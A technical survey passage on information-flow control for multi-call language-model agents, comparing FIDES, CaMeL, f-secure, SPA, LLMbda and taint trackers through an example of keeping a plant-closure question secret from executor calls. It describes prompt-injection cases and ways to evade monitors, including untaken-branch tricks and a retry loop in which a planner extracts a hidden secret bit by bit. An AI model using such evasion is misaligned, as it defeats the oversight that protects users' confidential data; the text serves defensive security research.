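label(s) = pc ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ).

Here ⊔ is the join, and the program-counter label, pc, starts as the query's label, so a step that uses no variables still carries that label. Even the fixed question of design A would carry R if it were a step in a plan for this root question. To send it, the programmer needs code outside the plan that makes the same eight calls whatever the company asked.

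### Label creep

A join can make a label stricter but never looser, so the labels in a long conversation drift towards the strictest one available. Researchers call this label creep. Suppose that, after a first round, the combining call outputs a request for executor 3 to explain why its plant's costs are above the average of all eight. The average depends on every plant's records, so its label excludes every executor. Executor 3 may not receive the average, although that one figure would reveal little about any single plant.

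*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) gives some indication of how often the join rule labels too much. The study paired places where a program inserts data into a prompt with sensitive operations that later use the model's output. The data reached the operation in 110 of 353 pairs from 62 files, so a rule that assumes every input reaches every output would have been right about only 31% of them. However, the study is about vulnerable code, and an input that cannot take over a command might still leak some information into the output.

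FIDES avoids some label creep by keeping restricted data in variables, outside the planner's conversation. Other researchers let the model read everything, then try to show that its output can carry a less restrictive label than the join of its input labels.

### Regenerating from fewer inputs

Siddiqui and colleagues took this approach in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2024). As Costa and colleagues describe it, the system identifies which messages influenced a response and generates the response again from those messages alone. The new response is about as useful as the old one and needs only those messages' labels. According to Zhong and colleagues, finding the messages by trying every subset could take a number of model calls that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and even the optimised version needs 16 to 64 extra calls for a lattice with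 four to six levels.

Zhong and colleagues replaced the search with a single screening step in RTBAS, an agent framework. The harness divides the conversation into labelled regions, and a screener predicts which of them the next output needs. The harness joins the labels of those regions and blanks out every region whose label is not at or below the joined label. The model then writes its output from what remains. If the output is a tool call that the policy forbids at the joined label, the harness asks the user to confirm it.

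One screener is a language model that reads the marked regions and lists the relevant ones. The other runs a small open model over the same text, measures how strongly each region affects the output, and feeds those measurements to a small neural network. This network was right 81% of the time on test data.

With GPT-4o as the agent, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy across 629 test cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents under prompt injection. Under attack, the loss in completed tasks relative to an undefended agent was less than 1% with the model screener and 3% with the attention-based one. Without attacks, the losses were 10% and 7.4%, respectively. The agent did worst on a suite of Slack tasks, completing only 22% and 33% of them, respectively. Many of these tasks require the agent to read an untrusted website and act on it, and no screener can help when the task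 needs the restricted text.

Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks to test for accidental leaks of private data. A harness that prompts the user for confirmation before every tool call did so needlessly in 11 of them, compared with 3 for the model screener and 6 for the attention-based screener. A harness that blanks out all private data failed to prompt the user when it should have in 19 tasks, compared with 4 for each screener. (The paper's definitions of its two error rates are the reverse of how it discusses them, and these counts follow the discussion.) The exact categories of private data on the model screener's labels matched the correct ones about 70% of the time, and those on the attention-based screener's labels matched about 57% of the time.

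They argue that such mistakes cannot compromise security, because the model never sees a region with a stricter label than the one the screener chose. This is true of the text the model reads. If the screener wrongly excludes the root question, the decomposer writes its subquestion without seeing the root question, so the subquestion may be useless but contains nothing copied from it. The choice of label can still leak information about the root question, because the screener read that question to choose the label.

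In a simplified version of regeneration, a harness runs the decomposer twice, first with the root question and then without it, and sends executor 5 the question from the second run only if it resembles the one from the first. The second run always produces a bland question about output. As in the earlier severance example, the first run produces a question about severance pay 90% of the time when plant 5 is under review and 1% of the time when another plant is. When it does, the two questions don't match, and the harness sends nothing. Executor 5 never receives the severance question, but anyone who notices that it received no question can infer a probability of about 93% that plant 5 is under review, the same probability they would have inferred from the severance question itself.

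The harness can close this leak by always sending the second version, but then the first version is unused and there was no reason to give the decomposer the root question. Regeneration cannot lower the subquestion's label if the subquestion depends on the root question, and if it doesn't, a programmer could have had it written by a call that never received the root question.

### Looking for traces of the secret

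*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which leaves the model's context alone and examines a log of the run afterwards. It records which sources could have reached a sensitive tool call, including through stored memory, and then looks for evidence that one of them did. The first checks look for the source's content in the call. NeuroTaint inserts a random marker into each source and searches for it later, then measures how much text the source and the call share, and then compares their meanings using numerical representations of the sentences. It also compares documents piece by piece to avoid missing a short passage in a long one.

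If these checks find nothing, a model receives the history with the source replaced by neutral text and judges whether the agent would still have made the call. A "no" suggests that the source influenced the decision even though none of its content appears in the call.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios they wrote for 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, information was meant to flow from the source to the call. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these 200 flows, a recall of 93.5%. It also flagged 16 scenarios that had no flow, so its precision was 92.1%. In ten of the 13 flows it missed, repeated paraphrasing or delayed retrieval from memory had left too little resemblance between the source and the call. In the other three, the source had changed the agent's action but left little trace in the call. Most of the false alarms involved calls on the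 same topic as the source, or facts that the model could have known without it.

In Cai and colleagues' comparison, FIDES did far worse, with 92 missed flows and 106 false alarms. These results are weak evidence about the join rule. FIDES raised no alarms on four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of the misses, and a tracker that labelled everything in those agents' contexts would very likely have raised some. The comparison probably reflects how they connected FIDES to the frameworks as much as how well its rule works.

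Recall on TaintBench can also count flows that never occurred as missed. Cai and colleagues labelled each scenario by the flow it was designed to produce, but a more cautious agent may never produce that flow. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, recall fell to 54.7%, partly because some attacks never reached the tool call.

A designer could apply NeuroTaint to the eight plants by making the root question the source and each call to an executor the sensitive action. The checks for similar text might well miss the severance question, since "Should we close plant 5?" and "What severance pay would this plant owe?" share few words. The neutral-text check would probably flag every subquestion, because removing the root question leaves the decomposer with nothing to decompose, so all of its subquestions would change. A more useful comparison would change only "plant 5" to "plant 3" in the root question,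 because the claim is about which plant the company named.

### Labels measured in bits

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes replacing hard labels with soft ones, which record how much information an output carries about each labelled input. It also suggests measuring influence by removing or changing inputs, or by working out the model's internal mechanism. In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) measure influence without rewriting the prompt. A model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers. GIF estimates how much an observer could learn from the model's next token about small, hypothetical random changes to the numbers for one passage.

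An exact calculation is impractical for a large model, so GIF approximates the model near the given prompt by a simpler channel, Y = AU + N. U is the random change, with variance τ in each direction, A describes how strongly the output responds, and N is independent random noise with variance 1. The information that passes through this channel has a closed form:

I(U; Y) = ½ log det(I + τAAᵀ),

where the I on the right is the identity matrix. If the output doesn't respond to the passage at all, A is zero and so is the score.

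In their example, an agent screens job applicants, and one CV contains an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of flow into the recommendation to the injected instruction, 27 to the trusted hiring criteria and 16 to the remaining neutral text. Štorek and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks with six open-weight models and report almost perfect recall. When a small model judged passages selected by GIF, the combination matched or beat GPT-5.5 as a judge at less than 1/81 of the inference cost.

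GIF measures how visible small numerical changes would be, and the score depends on the chosen size of those changes. Its bits are therefore different from the bits of leakage in the earlier severance example. The identity of one of eight plants contains only 3 bits, yet the neutral text in the hiring example scored 16. Štorek and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Lean that their score is an upper bound on the true flow, but only for small changes around one prompt and under certain regularity conditions. Replacing "plant 5" with "plant 3" is not a small change of this kind, so a low score does not show that the two questions would give an executor the same context. A low score can still help a designer decide which passages to examine first.

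### Can an estimate of influence lower a label?

Even a perfect measure of influence in one run would not be enough, because noninterference also concerns the runs that would have happened under other secrets. Suppose the decomposer asks an executor about leases only if that executor's plant is under review and is one of plants 1 to 4. The company names plant 5, so all eight executors receive the same bland question. If the tracker removes the plant's name, the decomposer writes the same question, and the tracker finds no influence. But as with Fenton's skipped assignment, the missing lease question still reveals information: executor 2, if it knows how the decomposer works, can infer that its own plant is not under review.

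Duplicated information can also mislead a tracker that tests inputs one at a time. If the plant's number appears both in the root question and in the name of an attached file, removing either leaves the other, so the tracker may miss the influence of both. NeuroTaint neutralises sources one at a time. Cai and colleagues provide for two sources that jointly cause an action, but that does not clearly cover the case where either would have been enough. Removing all the secret inputs together avoids this particular error.

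An estimate can justify a looser label only if the estimate alone doesn't determine what the executor receives. Regeneration meets this condition when the harness always sends the regenerated text. Otherwise the looser label is a prediction, and any claim that relies on it has to allow for wrong predictions.

In the severance example, suppose the harness replaces every severance question that the tracker detects with the bland question, and the tracker misses 6.5% of them, NeuroTaint's miss rate on TaintBench. Executor 5 then receives the severance question in 5.85% of runs when its plant is under review and in 0.065% of runs otherwise. Average leakage falls from 0.92 bits to about 0.08. But because the tracker cuts both percentages by the same factor, an executor that receives the question can still conclude with 93% probability that its plant is under review.

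The tracker is also more likely to fail at least once in a pipeline with many executors. If all eight subquestions in a run reveal the plant and the tracker has an independent 6.5% chance of missing each one, it misses at least one in about 42% of runs.

Misses are unlikely to be independent, though, and a benchmark's miss rate may not apply to this pipeline. NeuroTaint missed 10 of the 85 TaintBench flows that it could detect only by their meaning, but none of the 45 that left matching text. A decomposer that rephrases everything it reads produces mostly flows that can be detected only by meaning. If it words its most revealing subquestion similarly each time, the tracker may miss it every time. A claim that relies on the tracker therefore needs a miss rate measured on the pipeline's own subquestions, separately for each plant the company might name.

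## Arranging the calls so that secrets stay out of an executor's context

If the harness never puts a secret in a model call's context, a tracker doesn't have to estimate how much of the secret the call passed on. Several published designs use this principle to stop prompt injection. They withhold untrusted data from the planner, the model call that decides which tools to run, but let it read the user's full request, including any part that the executors must not learn.

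### The dual-LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed two models with different powers. The privileged model takes the user's request and can run tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other text that an attacker might have written, and it has no tools. Ordinary code, which he calls the controller, carries material between them. When a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

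1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email under the name $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name, without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a quarantined call with the prompt "Summarize this: $VAR1".
4. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and makes the call. It stores the summary as $VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
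5. The privileged model asks the controller to display $VAR2, and the controller fills in the text for the user.

The privileged model never receives the contents of the email or the summary. The one exception Willison allows is a category from a fixed list, because the controller can verify that the quarantined model returned only a permitted category.

The quarantined model has less information about the user's request than the privileged model does, but nothing guarantees this. It receives the email and a prompt that the privileged model wrote after reading the request, and no rule stops the privileged model from copying the whole request into that prompt. If the decomposer were the privileged model and the executors were quarantined models, the decomposer would not receive the eight plants' records, but each executor would receive whatever the decomposer wrote about plant 5.

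An executor's context is easy to list under this pattern because it contains only the prompt and the variables that the prompt names. An executor receives another's answer only if the privileged model instructs the controller to insert it.

### Selective hiding in FIDES

In Willison's pattern, the privileged model does not see even harmless results. Costa and colleagues' planner, FIDES, hides a result only when showing it would make the context's label more restrictive. The harness shows the planner the parts of each tool result whose labels may flow to the context, stores the other parts in memory, and replaces each of those with a variable name. In a list of emails, the planner might see the dates but only variable names for the subjects and bodies.

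One example task is to summarise the top three emails and send the summary to someone on Slack. The context starts out trusted because it holds only the user's request, but the emails are untrusted.

1. The planner calls the tool that reads three emails. The harness stores them as #read_emails_0 and shows the planner that name, so the context remains trusted.
2. The planner calls query_llm, a tool that makes a quarantined call, with a prompt to summarise #read_emails_0. The harness expands the variable, and the quarantined model reads the emails. The harness stores its summary as #query_llm_0 and labels it untrusted.
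3. The planner calls the tool that sends messages, with the user's contact as recipient and #query_llm_0 as the message. The harness replaces the variable with the summary just before it makes the call.

In the last step, the choice of tool and the recipient are labeled trusted, and only the message is labeled untrusted. A policy can therefore require a trusted recipient and accept an untrusted message. An instruction in an email could still make the quarantined model return an empty summary, but it could not change who receives the message. The planner also has an inspect tool, which puts a variable's contents into the conversation. If the planner had used this tool to write the summary itself, the whole context would have become untrusted, and a policy that requires a trusted context would have blocked the message.

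A model can guess from visible fields what it would have learned from a hidden one. In one of Costa and colleagues' banking tasks, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The harness had hidden the transaction's subject line but not its amount. The planner judged the transaction suspicious from the amount alone and changed the password without inspecting the subject line or violating any policy.

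FIDES could also hide data this way to keep it confidential, although Costa and colleagues created variables only for untrusted data in their experiments. With the reader labels from the eight-plant example, the harness would hide each plant's records from a decomposer that is not allowed to read them. But the algorithm hides only tool results. It adds the user's message directly to the conversation, so every prompt the planner writes for a quarantined call inherits the root question's label.

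By default, FIDES would not block such a prompt, because it assumes that no adversary sees a model's input. A programmer who wants to keep secrets out of the executors' context has to treat each quarantined call as a recipient and check its prompt like an outgoing message. The harness would then block every prompt that the planner wrote in its own words.

### Plans written as code

A plan that is safe from hostile instructions can still act on hostile data. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, using the address in the meeting notes. Under the dual-LLM pattern, the quarantined model extracts the address, and an attacker who can edit the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the planned steps in order but sends the document to the attacker.

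*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, points out this flaw and introduces CaMeL, a system that addresses it. Willison (2025) explains how in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model reads the request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python before any tool has returned data. To send a reminder to an address that appears in an email, the program fetches the email, makes a quarantined call that must return something in the form of an email address, and passes the result to the tool that sends email.

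A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Because the address came from an email, the interpreter treats it as untrusted and can ask the user before sending anything there. Garby and colleagues later found leaks in this tracking at branches and retries.

CaMeL's planner sees only the user's request, never any tool output. According to Willison, this also benefits privacy. Extracting data is easier than planning, so a small model on the user's own machine could handle the quarantined calls, and the company that hosts the planner would never receive the user's files. The same division could also help keep the decomposer's secrets from the executors. If the executors run on a different provider's model, the decomposer's provider cannot carry the plant's name into an executor's call through stored conversations.

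Writing the plan before reading any data does not by itself hide the root question from the executors, because the planner writes the plan after reading that question. Asked about plant 5, a planner of this kind could write either of these programs:

```
# every executor gets the same question
for p in plants:
    answers[p] = ask(COMMON_QUESTION, records[p])

# only executor 5 gets a question
answer = ask("What severance pay would this plant owe?", records[5])
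```

The questions and the list of recipients are complete before any executor reads a record. To protect the executors, both must also be complete before the planner reads the plant's name.

### A planner that reads trusted results

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* describes f-secure, a system that plans one step at a time and lets the planner read earlier results as long as they are trusted. A security monitor decides what the planner may read, and a rule-based program carries out the steps. (Its designers call that program the executor, but it is part of the harness and does not answer subquestions.) A request passes through six stages:

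1. When the user logs in, the monitor loads that user's labels, which might mark messages from colleagues as trusted.
2. The monitor loads the trusted parts of earlier results into the planner's context and leaves only references to the rest. The planner then writes the next step, with an instruction, the tool or model to use, the input and the expected output.
3. The monitor checks the step's syntax and sends a malformed step back to the planner.
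4. The rule-based program runs the step, using only the inputs that the step lists.
5. The monitor stores the result and adds a reference to it to the plan. If the step failed, the planner writes a new one.
6. When the planner signals that the plan is complete, the monitor returns the results to the user.

In one test, the user asked the system to notify a manager if any emailed budget exceeded $1,000. Two emails from colleagues gave budgets of $724 and $1,024. A third, from an attacker, contained instructions to forward the budgets. The monitor showed the planner only the two trusted emails, which were enough for it to decide to notify the manager.

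Theorem 6.2 concerns the execution trace π, which is the list of steps that the planner writes. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be two collections of information that agree on everything trusted but may differ in everything else. For every request q and every trace π,

Pr(π | q, Q₁) = Pr(π | q, Q₂).

An attacker who controls the untrusted data therefore cannot make any plan more or less likely. The theorem does not cover what the steps produce. A web page can still contain an instruction that makes the model summarising it refuse, so that the user gets no summary. The theorem also does not limit what any model learns about the request, because it compares only runs with the same q. A theorem about what the executors learn would have to compare runs in which the request names different plants.

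### Taking the secret out of the request

The equation becomes useful for executors if the secret is not in q. The harness can store the plant's name as data and use the monitor to keep it from the planner, just as it would keep out an attacker's email. Q₁ and Q₂ could then differ only in the plant's name, and by the theorem each list of steps would have the same probability whichever plant was named.

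An executor's context consists of its step's prompt and the data the step lists. If neither depends on the plant's name, the context has the same distribution for all eight plants, which is probabilistic noninterference. Steps that use the name must also either succeed for every plant or fail for every plant, because the planner writes a new step after each failure.

The user has to phrase the request so that the secret can be separated from it. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system for protecting personal information that relies on this. GAAP treats the user's prompt as public, so the user should refer to private data by name. For example, a user should ask whether someone of "my age" may vote instead of stating the age, and GAAP looks up the date of birth while it runs. It stores each piece of private data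 in a database under a name that also serves as its label.

In the eight-plant example, the manager could write "Should we close the plant named in the form?" The harness would store the name from the form in a variable that only the combining call may expand. Because the decomposer never reads the name, it can word the subquestions as it likes, as long as the executors are allowed to read the rest of the request. It could even ask about severance pay, if it chose all eight subquestions without using the variable. This keeps much of the flexibility of design C.

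Without the name, however, the decomposer cannot tailor its questions to the plant, and the company still pays for eight calls. The executors may also learn that the manager is considering a closure, but not which one. The plan must not use the variable to choose whom to ask, because a step that sends a question only to the plant named in the form would repeat the leak in design B, even though the decomposer wrote the step without knowing the name.

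### State that outlasts a request

Assistants often keep results for later requests, which gives hidden text another way into a planner's context. Girrens and Wang give the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep its details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account and a malicious instruction. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. If the agent puts the stored invoice in the context of Tuesday's planner, the instruction takes effect.

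The SPA system calls the planner once per request and has it write a complete plan. The planning language has only six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, making a quarantined call, displaying something to the user, branching on a condition, and looping over a list. A checker works out the labels for the whole plan, including both sides of every branch, before any tool runs. If the plan breaks the policy on tool inputs, SPA abandons the request. The planner gets no error message or second attempt, so it cannot keep adjusting a rejected plan until it passes.

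After a successful run, SPA stores each result as a value, a label, and a description. The value and label stay outside the planner's context. Later planners see the description, which states what the result represents, its purpose in the earlier plan, and which request produced it. On Tuesday, the description identifies the stored result as the invoice details, so the planner writes a plan that retrieves them and makes the payment. Retrieval restores the untrusted label, so the checker rejects the plan if the payment tool requires trusted input.

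This arrangement hides stored values from later planners but does not hide earlier requests. A planner receives records of previous requests, and the descriptions of stored values come from planners that read those requests. After a question about plant 5, the store might contain a result described as "severance cost of closing plant 5". A later planner that must not receive information about the closure would get it from the description alone. The descriptions would need confidentiality labels of their own, and the harness would have to filter them before each planning call.

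SPA gives a quarantined call only the prompt and inputs of the current step, so an executor's context contains nothing from the store unless the plan retrieves it. But the checker applies no policy to those inputs. Girrens and Wang consider one unnecessary because a quarantined call cannot act on the outside world. A designer who wants to restrict what data reaches the call could declare each executor as a tool instead, since SPA limits how confidential a tool's input may be.

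### Isolation written into the program

Garby and colleagues object that CaMeL and FIDES hard-code one division between models. Their language, LLMbda, gives programmers two operations for building this division or a different one. The first, `fork e`, saves the current conversation, runs `e` on a copy, then restores the original and returns the result. The second, `clear`, empties the conversation.

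In their example, a program explains the format of British postcodes to the model once and then extracts postcodes from three addresses, each in its own fork. All three calls read the explanation, but no call reads another's address or answer. Forking alone would therefore keep the executors ignorant of each other but not of the root question. If the conversation already contained the root question, every fork would inherit it. The program also has to clear the copy before it asks anything:

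```
let ask = \records.
  fork (let _ = clear in @(question + records))
```

Here `@` sends a prompt and returns the model's response. The executor receives only the question and the records. Afterwards the fork restores the earlier conversation, so the answer comes back to the program as a value. The decomposer receives it only if the program sends it. These two lines amount to a quarantined call if the model's response cannot run tools.

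An emptied conversation takes the program-counter label, so it is public only if no secret influenced the decision to reach this step. If the programmer forgot `clear`, every executor would receive the root question. Their answers would carry the root question's label, so a check on the answers would catch the mistake, but only after the executors had received the question.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents ELBA, a system built in Haskell that also leaves the arrangement to the program. A model writes code, and the code can call further models, each under the same policy as its parent or a stricter one. Before the code runs, a type checker rejects it if it breaks the policy. One policy that Zhou and colleagues want to express gives each customer a separate subagent that can access only that customer's data, much as each executor may read only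 its own plant's records.

A restriction on data and tools does not cover everything the parent puts in the prompt. In their bibliography example, the parent pastes a search result into its subagent's prompt. A decomposer could paste in the root question just as easily unless the policy also covered prompts.

### Tasks whose steps depend on the data

Some tasks allow the planner to fix every step without reading the data, and others do not. Costa and colleagues call them data-independent and data-dependent. Let D be the set of possible starting data, and let A(d) be the set of action sequences that complete the task when the data are d. An action sequence contains the tool calls and the final response but leaves out queries to the model. The task is data-independent if

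⋂ A(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D,

which means that at least one sequence works whatever the data turn out to be. The Slack task is data-independent because the same three calls work for any emails, although it needs a quarantined call to write the summary.

Another task is to read three emails, check whether any of them asks for a meeting, and create a calendar event if so. No fixed sequence of calls works both with and without a request. In FIDES, a quarantined call returns only yes or no, and the planner inspects the answer. If it is yes, another quarantined call extracts the details into a variable. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it, so only one bit of information about the emails enters the planner's context.

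Costa and colleagues classify more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark as data-dependent, compared with 10% of the travel tasks and 5% of the office tasks.

A plan with branches can handle some of these tasks without sending any information back to the planner. SPA's planner can write "if there is a meeting request, create the event" without receiving any information about which branch ran. This works only for branches that the planner can predict. If a user asks an assistant to complete today's to-do list, nobody can list the necessary actions before reading it.

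For such tasks, GAAP lets the plan specify which intermediate results go back to the model. The model then writes more code, and the system carries over the labels of everything the model read. Stanley and colleagues contrast this with CaMeL, which forbids a second round of planning and, in their view, therefore completes fewer tasks.

### Fixed and adaptive questions for the eight plants

The same test applies to the secret. Let B(s) be the set of call sequences that would give the manager a good answer if s were the plant under review. If one sequence belongs to B(s) for all eight plants, the harness can run it every time, and the executors learn nothing about s. Design A does this by sending the same fixed question to all the executors, which works as long as the question covers everything the decision might depend on.

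When different plants call for different questions, a programmer can often add questions to the fixed set. Suppose the decomposer would ask an executor about severance pay for a plant under review and about output for any other plant. The harness can ask all eight executors both questions, for a total of 16 instead of eight. The programmer can also write a condition into a question, as in "If this plant leases its site, how long does the lease have to run?" Each executor can check the condition against its own records, so the wording doesn't need to depend on the root question. This approach fails only when nobody can list the useful questions beforehand.

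The harness can ask follow-up questions without revealing the plant under review. A separate model call could read executor 3's answer, without the root question or the other answers, and write a follow-up for executor 3. If the programmer adds that call to the permitted readers of plant 3's records, the follow-up carries a label that executor 3 may read, and the harness can send it. The harness would do the same for all eight plants, whichever one the manager had named. Label creep would block a follow-up that also drew on the other plants' answers.

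A follow-up question that draws on the plant's name, however, can reveal information about that name even if every executor receives the same question. Suppose the combining call reads the root question and the first answers, finds that the decision depends on the penalty for breaking a lease, and asks all eight executors about the penalty. Suppose also that two of the eight plants lease their sites, and that the call asks about penalties only when the plant under review is one of them. An executor with this information and the records of a leased plant can raise its estimate of the probability that its plant is under review from 12.5% to 50%. The harness therefore has to block the question unless someone with authority over the root question declassifies it.

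## Leaks through branches, retries and refusals

In design B, the harness sends a fixed question only to the executor that holds the records of the plant under review. Even if every piece of text in that executor's context is correctly labeled as readable by the executor, the call itself reveals which plant is under review.

### What a call reveals

Suppose an executor sees only whether the harness called it, and all eight plants are equally likely beforehand. With probability 1/8 the harness calls, and the executor knows the plant for certain. With probability 7/8 it doesn't, which leaves seven equally likely plants. The average chance of naming the right plant is

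(1/8 × 1) + (7/8 × 1/7) = 1/4.

This is twice the original 1/8, so the min-entropy leakage is 1 bit. Birgisson and Sabelfeld, in *Multi-run security* (2011), cite a simpler rule that gives the same answer. If the program is deterministic and all secrets are equally likely, the leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible observations, which here is two. If k executors pool their observations, for any k up to 7, there are k + 1 possibilities, because either one of the k is called or none is. Two executors together learn 1.58 bits, and seven learn all 3.

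Mutual information, the average drop in uncertainty, is only 0.54 bits. A call removes all 3 bits of uncertainty but reaches a given executor only one time in eight, while the absence of a call removes 0.19 bits. Both averages understate the problem, because a call always reveals the plant to the executor that receives the question. Without a call the executor does not run, so only an observer that persists between calls, such as the company that hosts the executor, can learn anything from the absence of one.

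Design A eliminates the leakage but requires seven extra calls. The harness could make only three extra calls by calling the executor for the plant under review and three decoys chosen at random. Each executor that received the question would then have a 25% chance of being the one whose plant was under review, and the average leakage would be 0.65 bits. If the harness repeated the run, it would have to keep the same decoys. With fresh decoys, an observer who saw the same executor called twice could raise the estimate for that executor to 44%, and to 64% after a third call.

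### The program-counter label

To catch design B, a tracker must also label the decision to make the call, which is the job of the program-counter label, pc. It starts at the lowest label, and when the program tests a condition, pc rises to include the condition's label for as long as the program is inside the branch. An assignment x := e is then allowed only if

label(e) ⊔ pc → label(x).

The same rule applies to anything the program sends. A harness for design B might contain this code:

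```
for p in plants:
    if p == plant_under_review:
        answer = ask(COMMON_QUESTION, records[p])
```

The condition reads the plant's name, so pc takes the root question's label, R, inside the branch. No executor may read data labelled R, so the tracker refuses the call even though anyone may read the question in the call. If the programmer deletes the condition, the code becomes design A, pc stays public, and all eight calls go ahead.

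Two runs with different secrets may take different branches, but neither branch can change anything public, so the public data still match when the branches end. The tutorial *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back* (2022) uses this argument to prove termination-insensitive noninterference for a runtime monitor, treating code that runs in a secret context separately from code that runs in a public one.

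### The branch not taken

A monitor that runs alongside the program can examine only the side of a branch that the program takes, while a checker that reads the program beforehand can examine both. Fenton's program defeats the monitor because of this limit. Garby and colleagues found the same flaw in the interpreter of CaMeL, the system whose planner writes its whole plan as code.

In their example, an injected instruction tries to reveal whether a customer's bank balance exceeds a threshold by sending an email only if it does. CaMeL blocks the direct version, because the program sends the email inside a branch that depends on the balance. But the branch can change a variable instead, and CaMeL raises that variable's label only if the assignment actually runs. The same trick would hide design B from such a monitor:

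```
other = True; call = True
if plant_under_review == 5: other = False
if other: call = False
if call: ask(COMMON_QUESTION, records[5])
```

| After line | Plant 5 under review | Plant 3 under review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | `other` is false and secret | `other` is true and public |
| 3 | `call` is true and public | `call` is false and public |
| 4 | executor 5 receives the question | executor 5 receives nothing |

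Because the program skips the assignment on line 3 when plant 5 is under review, the last line appears to depend only on public data.

A planner with no reason to evade the monitor would probably write the direct version, but plans with branches are common. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports an average of 3.7 branches per plan across 242 CaMeL plans for the AgentDojo benchmark. On average, 1.9 of these depend on a model's output. The count does not show how many branches depend on confidential data.

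Garby and colleagues do not report a response or a fix from CaMeL's developers, so the current version may behave differently. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into a string literal made it trusted. If confidentiality labels disappeared in the same way, that would be worse than a missed branch, because a harness builds most of its prompts by inserting values into strings.

### Refusing the assignment

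In Denning's repair, the compiler adds an instruction to raise the label. This requires the program's text in advance, but an agent's model may write code during the run. LLMbda instead follows Austin and Flanagan's rule that a program inside a secret branch may not change anything public. In the example, the interpreter stops the run at line 2 if plant 5 is under review.

The variable no longer leaks the secret, but the refusal still reveals it. The run finishes normally for every other plant, so anyone who learns that a label check stopped this program knows that the company named plant 5. *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (2015) counts such a failed check as part of the one bit that termination-insensitive noninterference tolerates. The rule also stops harmless programs, such as one that sets a public flag in a secret branch and never reads the flag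 again.

The programmer could mark both variables secret from the start. The assignments would then be legal, but the interpreter would refuse the call on the last line, again only when plant 5 is under review. A checker like the one in SPA, which examines both sides of every branch before the plan runs, would reject the plan whichever plant the company named. The rejection would reveal nothing only if the planner had also written the plan without reading the plant's name.

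### Calls made before a run stops

The one-bit limit holds only if the observer sees nothing until the run ends. In *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (2008), Askarov, Hunt and colleagues describe a program that outputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, then enters an endless loop when it reaches the secret number, so the last number it outputs is the secret. A Denning-style checker accepts the program because only the endless loop depends on the secret, and that loop doesn't output or assign anything.

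In their experiment, the attack revealed a 32-bit secret in under six seconds on a 3 GHz processor. They estimated that a 50-bit credit card number would take about 18½ days, and considered the attack infeasible for an encryption key of 128 bits or more. A crash can leak the secret just as an endless loop can, so a refusal by a label check probably can too.

They also proved that such programs cannot do much better than trying every value in turn. If all values of an N-bit secret are equally likely, an observer who sees at most t outputs can guess the secret with probability at most

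(t + 1) / 2ᴺ.

This is reassuring for a long random key but useless for eight plants. With N = 3, seven outputs are enough for certainty.

A harness could leak in this way by accident. Suppose it sends the fixed question to executors 1 to 8 in turn. After each call, it checks whether that executor's plant is the one under review and, if so, tries to write the manager's confidential note to a public log. The label check blocks the write and stops the run. Executor 5 therefore receives the question only if the plant under review is plant 5 or later, so it can rule out the first four. Anyone who sees the list of calls can identify the plant under review, because it is the last executor's plant.

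The fix adds no overhead here. The harness should finish all eight calls before running any code that depends on the plant's name. If a later step fails, the harness should reuse the stored answers when it retries, because a second round of calls would reveal the failure to the executors.

### Retries

Even a program that leaks at most one bit per run can reveal the whole secret to someone who can run it repeatedly. Birgisson and Sabelfeld describe a program that loops forever if a secret number h and an input l both have a 1 in the same binary position. An attacker who supplies 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on learns one binary digit of h from each run. They tried this attack on a program that Jif, a version of Java with information-flow labels, had certified as secure. The program leaked about one bit per second, enough to reveal a credit card number within a minute.

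The second flaw that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL is that its monitor does not cover retries. The monitor runs inside the interpreter, but an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter asks the planner for a new plan after a failure. Each attempt starts with clean labels, even though the planner has received error messages from earlier attempts. CaMeL censors those messages to limit the damage, but Garby and colleagues note that this provides no formal guarantee. Censoring an error message also cannot hide that the attempt failed.

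A retry loop could reveal the plant's name to the planner even when the name is kept in a variable the planner may not read. If eight plants are numbered from 0 to 7, three binary digits identify each one. The planner writes one plan that attempts a forbidden action only if the first digit is 1, then two more that test the other digits in the same way. It can then identify the plant by seeing which plans failed. Its context is still labelled public, so it can put the plant's name in any subquestion.

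Birgisson and Sabelfeld's remedy is to prevent secret data and attacker-controlled data from jointly deciding whether a program terminates. They allow a loop that depends only on the secret, because it gives the same result on every run and so leaks at most one bit in total. In a pipeline with retries, whatever the planner changes after a failure is equivalent to the attacker's input, so a harness that reran the plan unchanged would be safer.

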